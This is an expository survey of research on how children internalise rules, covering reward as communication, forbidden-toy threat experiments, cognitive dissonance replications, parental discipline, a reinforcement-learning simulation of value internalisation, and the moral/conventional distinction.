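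Participants taught virtual dogs to walk along a garden path and into a house without stepping on the flowerbeds. The path took three steps, and a fourth led into the house. Suppose a teacher gives a treat worth 1 point for every correct step and a scolding worth −0.5 for every step back. Each training day lasts at most ten steps. A dog that walks straight into the house earns 4 points and ends the day. A dog that takes three steps forward, then steps back and forward again three times before entering the house, earns 5.5. Without a step limit, a dog that maximized its points would never enter the house.

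A dog that treated the rewards as messages would not have this problem. It would ask which behaviour the teacher was most likely to want, given the feedback so far:

P(target | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target) × P(target)

The target is the behaviour the teacher wants, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the dog thinks the teacher is equally likely to want it to go into the house or just to stay on the path, and she scolds it for stepping back along the path. If the probability of this scolding is 0.9 when the target is the house and 0.1 when it is the path, the dog should now be 90 per cent sure that the target is the house. It has learned something about the whole route from one scolding, which under the Rescorla–Wagner rule would only have made stepping back from that spot somewhat less attractive.

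In the first experiment, 39 people each gave feedback on 24 separate steps, using a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Thirty-six of them gave feedback containing at least one loop that a dog could walk repeatedly for a net reward. When the experiment was repeated, it made no difference whether the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments or only words.

These people might have removed the loops if they had seen a dog exploit them. Ho and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments, each with 180 people, using computer programs that learned from the feedback. Some programs treated the feedback as messages, and others were designed to collect as much reward as possible. People could teach both kinds to stay on the path. But the programs that treated feedback as messages were much more likely to learn to enter the goal, while the reward-collecting programs tended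 to walk around on the path collecting rewards. The people teaching the reward-collecting programs expected a bonus for training them well, but they did not reduce the rewards for steps along the way any more than the other teachers did. The results were similar when the learner appeared as a four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

This is strong evidence that people do not usually design rewards for a learner that only maximizes its total reward, but weaker evidence that they use rewards to send precise messages. In the first experiment, 16 of the 39 teachers rewarded the dog for being anywhere on the path, even when it was walking the wrong way, which neither account had predicted. The experiments also don't show how real children interpret rewards, since every learner was a program or an animation.

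Some evidence comes from how people interpret punishment and praise. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys a message. A punishment that worked only as an incentive would lose its force if it did no harm. Studies by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others, which Ho and colleagues describe, show that the meaning of praise depends on what the learner thinks the teacher knows. People took praise as a good sign when they believed the teacher did not know their ability, but as a bad sign when they believed the teacher did, perhaps because a teacher who praises an easy success seems to expect little of the learner.

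A learner who only accumulates rewards should gradually stop the rewarded behavior once the rewards end. A learner who has understood from the rewards what the teacher wants has less reason to stop, because the end of the rewards doesn't mean the teacher wants something else. This might be why praise did not reduce the toddlers' helping, whereas "For this, you get a cube" presented helping as half of an exchange that then ended. Ho and colleagues draw a similar connection with self-determination theory, in which rewards that seem controlling reduce interest and rewards that provide information about competence can increase it.

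Learning what someone wants is different from coming to want it. The girl whose parents praise her for sharing may understand that they want her to share, but still keep the whole biscuit when they are out. The same is true of punishment. A mild threat and a severe one can teach a child the same rule but leave the child with different attitudes to it.

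## Forbidden toys: how children come to keep a rule when no adult is watching

### Two threats and five toys

A parent can forbid a child something with a mild threat or a severe one, and either may work while the parent is nearby. *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior* (Aronson and Carlsmith, 1963) tested whether the two threats leave a child liking the forbidden thing equally, in 22 children of about four at the Harvard Preschool. An experimenter the children knew well had each child rank five toys, including a battery-powered tank and a fire engine, by choosing between two at a time. He then put the child's second favourite on a table, told her not to play with it, and left her alone with the toys for ten minutes.

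In the mild version, he said he would be annoyed if she played with it. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think she was just a baby. Each child went through both versions about 45 days apart, half of them in each order. Through a one-way mirror the experimenter saw one or two children touch the forbidden toy, but none played with it under either threat. He then came back, let the child play briefly with everything, and asked for the ranking again:

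| Version | Children | Toy rose in ranking | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 22 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat | 22 | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Toy taken away, no threat | 11 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The last row comes from a session several weeks later, when the experimenter made no threat and took the second-ranked toy with him as he left. The toy rose in the ranking for 64 per cent of the children, perhaps because they had tired of the other four. It rose for the same percentage after the severe threat, so that threat probably didn't make the toy more appealing. The mild threat made some children like the toy less, even though children generally tended to like it more.

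The evidence that the change lasted is weaker. Of the 11 children who had the mild threat first, five ranked the toy lower 45 days later and one ranked it higher. Of the 11 who had the severe threat first, two ranked it lower and three higher. With so few children, this difference could easily be due to chance. Rankings also don't show whether a child will keep a rule. The experimenter had already let all the children play with the toy before the second ranking.

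### The robot several weeks later

Jonathan Freedman tested whether the rule lasted in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). He told boys of primary-school age not to play with a battery-powered robot, using either a mild or a severe threat, and left them alone with it. Nearly all obeyed. Several weeks later, those who had obeyed got another chance to play with the robot, with a different adult and no threat. At least two thirds of the boys who had heard the severe threat played with it, compared with about a third of those who had heard the mild one.

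Freedman also included boys who heard the same threats while the adult stayed in the room. The severity of the threat made little difference to their later behavior. A mild threat therefore seems to have a lasting effect only if the child had a real chance to disobey and did not take it.

If the boys had been avoiding the robot only to escape punishment, both groups should have played with it once the threat was gone. Most of the severe-threat group did, but most of the mild-threat group kept to the rule even though nobody was enforcing it. The experiment doesn't show whether these boys had lost interest in the robot or had come to think that playing with it was wrong.

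A 1973 experiment by Mark Lepper favours the second explanation. Three weeks later, children who had left a toy alone under a mild threat were less likely to falsify their scores in a game to win a prize than children who had left it alone under a severe threat. Liking the toy less would give a child no reason to cheat less at something else. But she might have concluded from her own good behaviour that she was honest, as self-perception theory would suggest.

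### Dissonance and insufficient justification

Aronson and Carlsmith based their prediction on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict, and they try to reduce the discomfort by changing one or adding new ones. Here, the child's thought "I want that toy" conflicts with "I am not playing with it". A severe threat resolves most of the conflict because it gives her a good reason not to play. A mild threat gives her only a poor reason, which psychologists call insufficient justification, so she finds another by deciding that the toy isn't much good.

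Festinger and Carlsmith put this more formally in 1959. Let D stand for all the thoughts that conflict with what a person has done, weighted by their importance, and C for all those that support it. The amount of dissonance then depends on

D / (D + C)

Suppose a child's liking for the toy gives D a value of 2, a mild threat gives C a value of 1, and a severe threat gives C a value of 6. Her dissonance is 2/3 (0.67) after the mild threat and 2/8 (0.25) after the severe one. If the mildly threatened child decides that she hardly likes the toy, so that D falls to 0.5, her dissonance drops to 0.33. These numbers are invented, since nobody can measure thoughts on such a scale, but dissonance is higher after the mild threat with any numbers that give the severe threat a larger value.

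Festinger and Carlsmith expected the most dissonance when a threat or reward is only just enough to produce the behaviour. In the formula, dissonance is greatest when C is zero, which seems to favour making no threat, but a child who has heard no threat will probably play with the toy, and then she has nothing to justify.

Ordinary reinforcement doesn't predict this result. A child given the severe threat expects a worse outcome from playing with the toy, so she should later avoid it at least as much as a child given the mild threat. The result resembles the overjustification effect, with a threat in place of a prize.

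### An adult test in 39 laboratories

The forbidden-toy experiments are small and old, and the best recent test of dissonance used adults. In a method called induced compliance, researchers get people to argue against their own opinion and then see whether the opinion shifts. Early experiments varied how much people were paid to do this, and later ones varied how free they felt to refuse. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance* recounts that leading researchers came to regard choice as necessary for the effect. A person who had no choice can blame the experimenter for what they argued, much as a severely threatened child can explain leaving the toy alone by the threat.

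Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the students who argued against their own opinion had to write in favour of higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminded some of them that they were free to refuse, and simply told others to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, proposed other topics for a university committee to consider. All three measures use nine-point scales:

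| Essay | How free students felt to refuse | Support for the policy afterwards | Change since an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against own opinion, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Against own opinion, told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Students who heard the reminder felt freer, but it had no detectable effect on their opinions. Arguing for the policy made students slightly more favourable to it than writing about something else did, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Vaidis and colleagues based their study on a 1983 experiment with ten people in each group, in which the reported effect of choice was 2.4 standard deviations.

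The students who argued against their own opinion may have shifted slightly because they persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. Dissonance could also explain the small shift, since arguing against one's own opinion creates a conflict with or without a choice, and these students reported feeling more conflicted than the third group. But if they had changed their opinions to relieve this feeling, adjusting for it should have shrunk the difference between the groups, and the difference grew instead.

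*From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, a commentary on the replication, points out that students who wrote an essay against their own opinion shifted towards its position only if they said they had felt free to refuse. This fits the theory, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to feel free, and students who found the arguments fairly convincing may have felt less coerced by the task. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to the commentaries, Sleegers (2024) notes that many dissonance studies have had too few participants to give reliable results.

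This evidence weakens the case for dissonance as the explanation of the forbidden-toy results, but it doesn't directly refute the results themselves. Vaidis and colleagues varied choice rather than the size of a threat, and they asked students for an opinion instead of leaving them alone with something they wanted. Still, if reducing outside pressure on thousands of adults has no effect on their attitudes, the large effects in a few dozen children need a replication of similar quality before parents or teachers rely on them. The finding that many children keep a rule after a mild threat could be right even if dissonance isn't the reason.

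### Learning by watching a model

Psychologists call it internalisation when a child comes to follow a rule even though the people who first upheld it are neither present nor offering a reward. Threats are only one possible cause. Albert Bandura argued that children learn much of their behaviour, including their standards for judging themselves, by watching other people.

In Bandura's best-known experiment, published in 1961, nursery school children watched an adult beat up an inflatable clown called Bobo. Later, in another room and without that adult, they were much more aggressive towards the doll than children who had watched a calm adult or no adult. The Association for Psychological Science's *Bandura and Bobo* reports that the children who saw the attack also invented new ways to hurt the doll, such as throwing darts. Nobody had rewarded them for aggression, so watching the adult was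 enough of a training signal.

A follow-up in 1965 showed that children can learn a behaviour without adopting it. Bandura showed children a film in which an adult attacked the doll and then was rewarded, was punished or faced no consequences. Those who saw the punishment imitated the adult less. But when Bandura offered all the children treats for showing what the adult had done, the difference disappeared, which showed that the groups remembered the behaviour about equally well.

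Bandura came closest to studying internalisation in an experiment he published with Carol Kupers in 1964. Children watched someone play a bowling game beside a bowl of sweets. Some saw the player take sweets only after a high score, and others saw the player take them after a low score. When their own turn came, the children could take as many sweets as they liked, yet they tended to apply the standard they had seen. This is good evidence that children pick up rules for rewarding themselves by watching others, but the experiment covers only a few minutes in a laboratory, and the children may have thought they were learning how to play the game.

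### Explaining a victim's distress

Martin Hoffman thought that children come to care about a rule when they connect their own behaviour with someone else's suffering. He distinguished three kinds of discipline: using force, threats or loss of privileges; withdrawing affection; and explaining how the child has hurt someone, which he called induction. Telling a child "You made him cry when you took his truck" directs her attention to the boy and draws on her empathy, whereas only shouting at her directs her attention to the parent. After induction she feels guilty, and she may later feel a little of that guilt when she is tempted to do the same thing, whether or not a parent is there.

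In 1967, Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein studied how parents' discipline related to the moral behaviour of 12- and 13-year-olds. Middle-class children whose mothers often explained the effects of misbehaviour showed more guilt and consideration for others, while those whose mothers relied on force showed less. The pattern was much weaker in working-class families, and fathers' discipline was hardly related to the children's behaviour.

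Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues trained 16 mothers to record, over nine months, what happened whenever their toddlers caused or saw distress. Toddlers were more likely to try to make amends and to comfort others if their mothers explained with strong feeling what the child had done to the victim. Calm explanations seemed less effective. This is a problem for Hoffman's account, because a mother who explains with strong feeling also shows that she is upset, and her child may be responding to that.

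Experiments can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the kind of parent who gives it. In the early 1980s, Leon Kuczynski asked nine- and ten-year-olds to do a dull job without looking at some attractive toys. Children told how looking would inconvenience the experimenter worked better when left alone than those told how it would inconvenience themselves. The effect fits Hoffman's theory, though the children were alone only briefly and the harm was trivial.

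### Understanding the message and accepting it

Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued in 1994 that no type of discipline works equally well for all children and misdeeds. To internalise a parent's value, a child must perceive accurately what the parent wants and accept it. She is more likely to understand a message that is clear, consistent and suited to her age. She is more likely to accept it if it seems fair and appropriate to what she did, she is on good terms with the parent, and she feels the conclusion is partly her own.

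This account explains two ways discipline can fail. A child whose mother says "That wasn't very nice" may not know whether she means the hitting or the noise. A teenager may know exactly what his father thinks about church attendance and reject it. The account is also consistent with the forbidden-toy results, since a severe threat makes the adult's wishes very clear but gives the child little sense of having decided for herself.

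Ariel Knafo and Shalom Schwartz tested the first step by asking several hundred Israeli teenagers what values they thought their parents wanted them to hold, and comparing their answers with what their parents said. The teenagers were more accurate when they saw their parents as warm and consistent, and less accurate when they saw them as indifferent or inclined to withdraw affection. Separating the two steps is useful because comparing only parents' values with children's doesn't show whether a child misunderstood or disagreed. But so many things can affect acceptance in Grusec and Goodnow's account that it is hard to think of a result that would count against it.

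### Willing and merely situational compliance

Grazyna Kochanska noticed that children obey their mothers in two ways. Some put toys away eagerly, without reminders, as if the job were their own. Kochanska called this committed compliance. Others cooperate but stop as soon as their mother stops prompting, which she called situational compliance. She expected only committed compliance to develop into internalisation.

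In a 2001 study, Kochanska and colleagues followed 108 children, observing them at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. In one task the mother asked the child to tidy up toys, and in another she told the child not to touch some attractive toys within reach. For each short interval, the researchers coded whether the child was complying willingly, complying only under direction, or resisting. They also recorded what the child did when left alone with the rule still in force.

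Children found it easier to obey a prohibition than to keep tidying. Those who complied more willingly with their mothers were also more likely to keep the rule when alone, but situational compliance did not predict whether children kept it. Two children can therefore be equally obedient while their mother is in the room and behave differently after she leaves.

Kochanska's group later followed about 100 families for longer, testing at 25, 38 and 52 months whether the children kept each parent's rules when alone. At six and a half, the children who had kept the rules more consistently were doing better and had fewer behaviour problems. In a puppet interview a year earlier, they had also tended to describe themselves as children who own up and feel bad about doing wrong.

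The best kind of discipline seemed to depend on the child's temperament. Gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience in fearful children but made little difference in fearless ones, for whom a close, cooperative relationship with the mother mattered more. If so, the forbidden-toy experiments may have mixed children who found even "I would be annoyed" alarming with others who barely noticed it.

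### Shared genes and children's effects on parents

Most of this evidence is correlational, and parents also pass on their genes. A patient mother may explain things calmly and also have a child who inherited her patience. That child would keep rules well even if the explanations did nothing. Twin studies can estimate how much of a trait's variation is genetic, but Kochanska's main studies observed one child in each family.

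Children also influence how their parents treat them. It is easier to reason gently with a child who listens than with one who is throwing things. Kathleen Anderson, Hugh Lytton and David Romney showed this influence in 1986 by having mothers interact with other people's sons as well as their own. Mothers gave more commands and negative responses to boys with serious conduct problems, whether or not their own sons had such problems.

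Adoption studies show that genes can contribute to this influence. Thomas O'Connor and colleagues reported in 1998 that adoptive parents disciplined children more harshly when the birth mother had a history of antisocial behaviour. The adoptive parents were not genetically related to these children, so they were probably reacting to how the children behaved.

Following children over time only partly shows what causes rule-keeping. If willing compliance at 22 months predicts rule-keeping at 45 months, the rule-keeping can't have caused the earlier compliance, but an easy temperament could have caused both. Randomised trials of parent training avoid this problem, and they find that changing how parents behave can reduce children's disruptive behaviour. But they rely heavily on parents' reports and seldom test what children do when they believe nobody can see them.

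### A caregiver who leaves a simulated learner

These accounts describe conditions that favour internalisation, but they explain little about how the learning happens. Approval has advantages as a training signal. As *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* points out, being scolded is a safer way for a child to learn not to eat poisonous mushrooms than eating one. But under a simple reinforcement rule, behaviour learned through approval should fade once the approval stops.

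Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, propose that children learn to predict their caregiver's approval and then reward themselves with the prediction. They tested the idea in a simulation where an agent moves around a small grid with three obstacles and a green square, all in random positions. The agent loses 0.045 points for each step forward and, while a simulated caregiver is present, gets 0.4 points for reaching the square. A route with four forward steps therefore earns 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 points when the caregiver is present and loses 0.18 points when the caregiver is absent.

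The caregiver left after 6,000 rounds. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which had been getting steadily better at reaching the square, soon stopped reaching it at all. A second agent had a separate network that learned, from the same rewards, to predict how much the caregiver would give for any action in any situation. Its total reward was

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

Rₑ is the reward or cost from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the reward that the internal model predicts. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent, so the internal reward replaces the caregiver's reward as soon as she leaves. This agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

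The internal model also helped in unfamiliar surroundings. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle and moved them to grids with five. Agents that could keep learning from their internal reward did better than agents that only repeated what they had learned, and about as well as agents that still had a caregiver. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second character reached the square, and the agent had to move a boulder out of the way for this to happen. With an internal model, the agent kept helping after the caregiver had gone.

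The results were different when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on too little data, a twelfth of the earlier amount. After the caregiver left, the agent collected more and more internal reward while reaching the green square less often. In some cases it went round in loops that the faulty model rewarded. Participants who trained virtual dogs in Ho's experiments also created loops, but they did so through the rewards they gave. Here the caregiver's rewards were sound, but the agent had learned them wrongly, so behaviour that earned it internal reward diverged from what the caregiver had rewarded.

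A simulation like this can show that a mechanism produces a result, but not that children have that mechanism. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built in some of what a theory of internalisation needs to explain. Their agent values the caregiver's approval from the start and finds its own prediction of approval equally rewarding. It cannot understand a rule and reject it, as the teenagers Grusec and Goodnow describe can. Its internal model also stops learning when the caregiver leaves, so the internal reward does not fade however long she is away. The agent has a single, perfectly consistent caregiver, whereas children have usually seen adults disagree about the rules.

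Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also acknowledge that having the caregiver reward only the final result is a simplification. A real parent would probably praise a child for moving the boulder, and the child would have to work out whether moving boulders was good in itself or only a way of helping. An agent that couldn't work this out would learn to move boulders whether or not anyone needed to get past.

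The simulation suggests a way to look for an internal reward in children. A child who leaves a shelf of toys alone after her mother has gone might be acting from habit. In the simulation, going from one obstacle to five separates habit from internal reward, because the old responses are no longer enough. An equivalent test for a child would be one where she can keep the rule only by doing something she has never practised, such as moving a forbidden toy out of her younger brother's reach when no adult is there to approve.

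## Moral rules and conventions: how children tell them apart

A nursery teacher may tell a child off in much the same way for hitting a classmate and for coming to school in pyjamas. If the child learned both rules only from the teacher's disapproval, she should think that either act would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Many young children think this about wearing pyjamas, but they think hitting would still be wrong.

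### Would it be wrong if the teacher allowed it?

In the 1970s, the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel began to study how children distinguish moral rules from conventions, and Judith Smetana, Larry Nucci and others developed the work with him. They tell a child a short story in which someone breaks a rule, then ask whether the act was wrong and why. They also ask whether it would be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, or if it happened at a school in another country. Turiel classes the child's judgement as moral if she thinks the act would be wrong even then, and as conventional if she thinks it is wrong only where a rule forbids it.

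By their fourth birthday, most children treat moral rules differently from conventions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. They say hitting is wrong everywhere because it hurts, but that children may call a teacher by her first name if the school permits it. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts more than 100 studies in which preschoolers made moral judgements of this kind. The distinction seems to develop gradually. In 1990, Smetana and Braeges found no sign of it in children just over two. Children of almost three thought moral offences were wrong in more places than conventional ones, and by three and a half they also thought moral offences depended less on rules and authority.

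Not every study finds that four-year-olds distinguish moral rules from conventions. In *No Fair!*, four-year-olds said the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it in 70 per cent of their answers about moral offences and 64 per cent of their answers about conventional ones, a gap too small to be reliable. They may have answered this way because they found it hard to imagine the teacher permitting something she usually forbids.

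Children may also be responding to the seriousness of an offence rather than its kind. Hitting is usually worse than wearing the wrong clothes. In a 2002 conference paper, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported that children no longer distinguished between moral and conventional offences when the two were matched for seriousness. If that result is sound, it is a serious problem for Turiel's theory, though a conference paper is weak evidence against dozens of published studies.

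### Piaget and Kohlberg: from obedience to principle

Turiel was arguing against two earlier psychologists who thought that young children see all rules alike. In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Jean Piaget described asking Swiss children about the rules of marbles and about lying and stealing. MoralEdK12's *Moral Development and Education* recounts that younger children called lies "naughty words" and could rarely explain why they shouldn't tell them, while older ones said that a lie is meant to deceive. Piaget called the younger children's morality heteronomous, meaning they treat rules as fixed commands from adults.

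Piaget thought that children outgrow this view mainly by playing with other children. Children playing marbles must settle their own disputes, so they discover that they can change the rules if everyone agrees and that a rule should be fair to all of them. A five-year-old can't bargain with her father as an equal. Macmillan's *Moral Judgment*, a textbook chapter, notes that he gave peers more credit than adults for progress in moral reasoning.

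Turiel's results suggest that Piaget underestimated young children, but adult authority affects how they see rules. In *Children's understanding of social rules and social status*, 129 children aged four to nine heard stories in which adults or children invented, broke or changed a rule. The participants thought conventions invented by adults were harder to change than those invented by children. They found it almost as unacceptable for a child to change an adult's rule as for anyone to change a moral rule.

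Lawrence Kohlberg, who taught Turiel, extended Piaget's approach to adolescents and adults. He asked people about dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that his dying wife needs and he can't afford. Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave, whichever answer they chose, and sorted them into six stages. Applied to hitting, the stages look roughly like this:

| Stage | A typical reason not to hit someone |
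|---|---|
| 1 | You will be punished |
| 2 | He might hit you back |
| 3 | Other people will think badly of you |
| 4 | Society needs everyone to obey the law |
| 5 | People have rights that a fair society would agree to protect |
| 6 | You couldn't accept a rule that allowed it if you might be the victim |

Kohlberg believed that everyone passes through the stages in this order, though many people stop before the end. His main evidence, published with Anne Colby and others in 1983, came from 58 men whom the researchers had interviewed every three or four years for two decades, starting when they were 10, 13 or 16. None skipped a stage, and they rarely moved down one. Few reached stage 5, and Kohlberg's team dropped stage 6 from the scoring because hardly anyone's answers fitted it.

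The study is unusually long, but it isn't an entirely independent test of the theory. Some of the men had seemed to return to lower stages during college, and the researchers revised the stages and the scoring partly in response. The final analysis therefore applied the new scoring to some of the answers used to develop it.

John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries in 1985. He found good support for the order of Kohlberg's first four stages, but no stage 5 reasoning in traditional village societies. This might mean that village life gives people less practice in that kind of argument. Snarey thought the scoring also missed principled reasons that Kohlberg had not anticipated, such as appeals to community solidarity.

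Carol Gilligan objected that Kohlberg had built his stages from interviews with boys. She argued that women think about moral problems more in terms of care for particular people, which Kohlberg's system places at stage 3. Later evidence supports only a mild version of this criticism. Lawrence Walker's 1984 review found that men and women scored differently in only a few samples. Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined many studies in 2000 and found that women used care reasoning slightly more (*d* = 0.28) and men used justice reasoning slightly more (*d* = 0.19). Still, Gilligan's point that the system undervalues care doesn't depend on whether women use it more.

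Kohlberg and Turiel may contradict each other less than they seem to. Kohlberg asked people to defend their answers to hard dilemmas, and the youngest boys in his long-term study were ten, while Turiel asked preschoolers simple questions about familiar events. Four-year-olds may know that hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it, long before they can explain why.

### Turiel: separate domains

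Turiel holds that children acquire moral and conventional knowledge separately, from different kinds of experience. When one child pushes another off a swing, a child who is watching can see that the victim is in pain, remember being hurt herself, and compare what happened with what would have happened without the push. Even if no adult says anything, she can conclude that people shouldn't push each other. She can't work out in the same way that wearing pyjamas to school is wrong, because nothing bad happens unless someone objects.

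Nucci and Turiel supported this account by observing preschools in the 1970s. When one child hit another or took a toy, the victim responded, but when a child broke a convention, it was mostly adults who reacted. So children get different evidence about the two kinds of rule, even if a teacher enforces both with the same words.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a gap in this account. "It would be better if nobody got hurt" doesn't logically imply that people ought not to hit. The child needs another premise, and Turiel doesn't explain where it comes from.

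Critics also doubt that all cultures draw the line between morals and conventions in the same place. In 1987 Richard Shweder and colleagues compared Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar with Americans in Chicago. Both groups thought it wrong to kick a sleeping dog. The Indians also thought it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish regularly or for an eldest son to eat chicken the day after his father's death, and they didn't see these rules as just local custom. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either act.

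Turiel replied that the two groups agreed about morality but disagreed about the facts. The Indian participants believed that the son's meal would stop his father's soul from reaching salvation, and that fish would arouse the widow and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. People who believe this think that eating these foods hurts someone. The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the followers of almost any rule might believe that it prevents some harm.

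### Haidt: intuition first, reasoning afterwards

Jonathan Haidt tried to get round Turiel's reply by asking people whether anyone was hurt. In 1993 he and his colleagues told people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about acts such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. Many people condemned these acts. Poorer participants were more likely to see them as morally wrong, and wealth made more difference than city. However, Haidt asked whether the act deserved punishment, not whether an authority could permit it, and people may want to punish a breach of convention too. Later, in Mongolia and China, Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues asked questions much closer to Turiel's. Their participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they described as harmless.

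Haidt developed these findings into his social intuitionist model in 2001. In this model, a person hears about an act and immediately feels that it is wrong. She then looks for reasons, mostly to persuade other people. Her reasons may change somebody else's intuitions. She may also reason her way to a new view alone, but Haidt thinks this is rare. A child who says that hitting is wrong "because it hurts" might therefore be justifying a reaction she already had.

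Haidt's best-known evidence is an experiment in which students judged a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception. Many students condemned it because of the risk to a baby or to the relationship. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, they admitted that they had no reason but didn't change their minds. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many people don't believe that such an encounter would be harmless, so they do have a reason to condemn it, even if the interviewer won't accept it.

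The philosopher Shaun Nichols also gave emotion a central place in his earlier work, proposing in 2002 that children learn all rules from other people but treat a rule as more than a convention when breaking it arouses strong feelings. He tested this by asking people about a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it. They tended to say this would be wrong even if the host allowed it, as they did for hitting. But when Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether anyone suffered, 71 per cent said the spitting affected the other guests. These people were more likely to say that the host couldn't make it acceptable, which suggests they were judging harm, not just reacting with disgust.

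Studies of psychopaths, who show little guilt or empathy, once seemed to support the emotional account. In 1995 James Blair reported that ten psychopathic prisoners did not distinguish moral rules from conventions, while ten other prisoners did. But a 2012 study of 109 offenders found that their overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they made the distinction. People may therefore be able to recognise a moral rule without strong feelings, even if they need such feelings to care about it.

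### Nichols: inferring a rule's scope from examples

Nichols has since argued, most fully in *Rational Rules* (2021), that children use sound statistical reasoning to work out how far a rule extends. His main example is the distinction between doing and allowing. Most people think causing a bad outcome is worse than letting it happen, yet parents hardly ever explain this to children. Some philosophers conclude that the distinction must be innate, but Nichols thinks children could infer it from the examples of rule-breaking they hear about.

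Suppose a new pupil knows her school has a rule about toys on the windowsill. The rule may forbid only putting toys there (the narrow rule), or it may also forbid leaving a toy that someone else put there (the wide rule). Suppose there are four equally common ways to break the narrow rule, and the wide rule adds four more. The pupil sees the teacher scold three children, each of whom had put a toy on the windowsill.

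If the rule is narrow, each of these examples had a probability of 1/4, so the probability of all three is (1/4)³ = 1/64. If it is wide, each had a probability of 1/8, and the probability of all three is (1/8)³ = 1/512. A pupil who began by thinking the two rules equally likely should now believe in the narrow one with a probability of

(1/64) / (1/64 + 1/512) = 8/9, or about 0.89

The wide rule, which also forbids leaving a toy, could have produced the same three scoldings, but it would be surprising if none of them were for leaving one. A single scolding for leaving a toy would show that the wide rule applies, because the narrow rule doesn't forbid it. Nichols and colleagues found in 2016 that adults who learned unfamiliar rules from examples drew roughly these conclusions. They also searched transcripts of adults talking to young children and found that nearly all of the prohibitions concerned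 things the child had done rather than allowed to happen.

The same reasoning could help a child tell the rule against hitting from the rule against wearing pyjamas. Suppose she splits her time equally among four places, including school, and has seen adults object to pyjamas three times, always at school. If pyjamas were wrong everywhere, the chance that all three objections came at school would be 1/64, so she should suspect a school rule. But she has probably seen adults object to hitting at home, at school and in the park, which suggests a more general rule. These inferences assume that she has seen a fair sample of the objections. If she hardly ever saw anyone wear pyjamas in the park, she would learn little from seeing nobody object to them there.

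In 2023, Scott Partington, Nichols and Tamar Kushnir tested whether children use examples of violations to infer which groups a rule covers. They showed adults and children members of one or two made-up groups breaking an unfamiliar rule, then asked whether the rule applied to everyone. Adults and children aged seven and eight drew sensible conclusions from the pattern of examples, but children aged five and six tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless. This is a problem for a purely statistical explanation of Turiel's findings, because many children under five already say that a school's dress rule doesn't apply at other schools. Children may reason this way about places earlier than about groups, or they may rely on something simpler, such as whether anyone cried.

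The pupil can use statistical learning to choose between the narrow and the wide rule only if she can already think of both. Nichols's account doesn't by itself explain why she considers these rules and not, say, one that applies only on Tuesdays.

### Harms outside the schoolyard

Nearly all of the early studies used harms that small children know about, such as hitting and hair-pulling. Even Blair asked convicted killers about playground offences. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, wanted to know whether people also treat more adult harms as wrong regardless of authority. They recruited 1,635 adults through the internet and gave each of them one of nine pairs of scenarios. In one, a sergeant abuses trainee commandos during mock interrogations, either against orders or with his superiors' approval. The table shows how many people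 said that each act was OK:

| Act | When forbidden | When allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 9% | 58% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Whipping a drunken sailor | 6% | 22% |
| Abusing prisoners | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% |

Permission made every act more acceptable. Many more participants accepted whipping on a ship when it was set 300 years ago than when it was set in 2004. Kelly and colleagues conclude that harm does not reliably produce the pattern of answers that Turiel calls moral. They also found evidence against the idea that strong feelings make people apply a rule everywhere. Eating dead relatives at a funeral presumably disgusted most participants, but 74 per cent accepted it in foreign cultures and 56 per cent in California.

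For four of the six acts, most participants still said the act was not OK when the authorities allowed it, so the results don't show that people treat harm as a mere convention. The order of the scenarios also affected people's answers in most of the sets, and Kelly and colleagues say they can't explain why.

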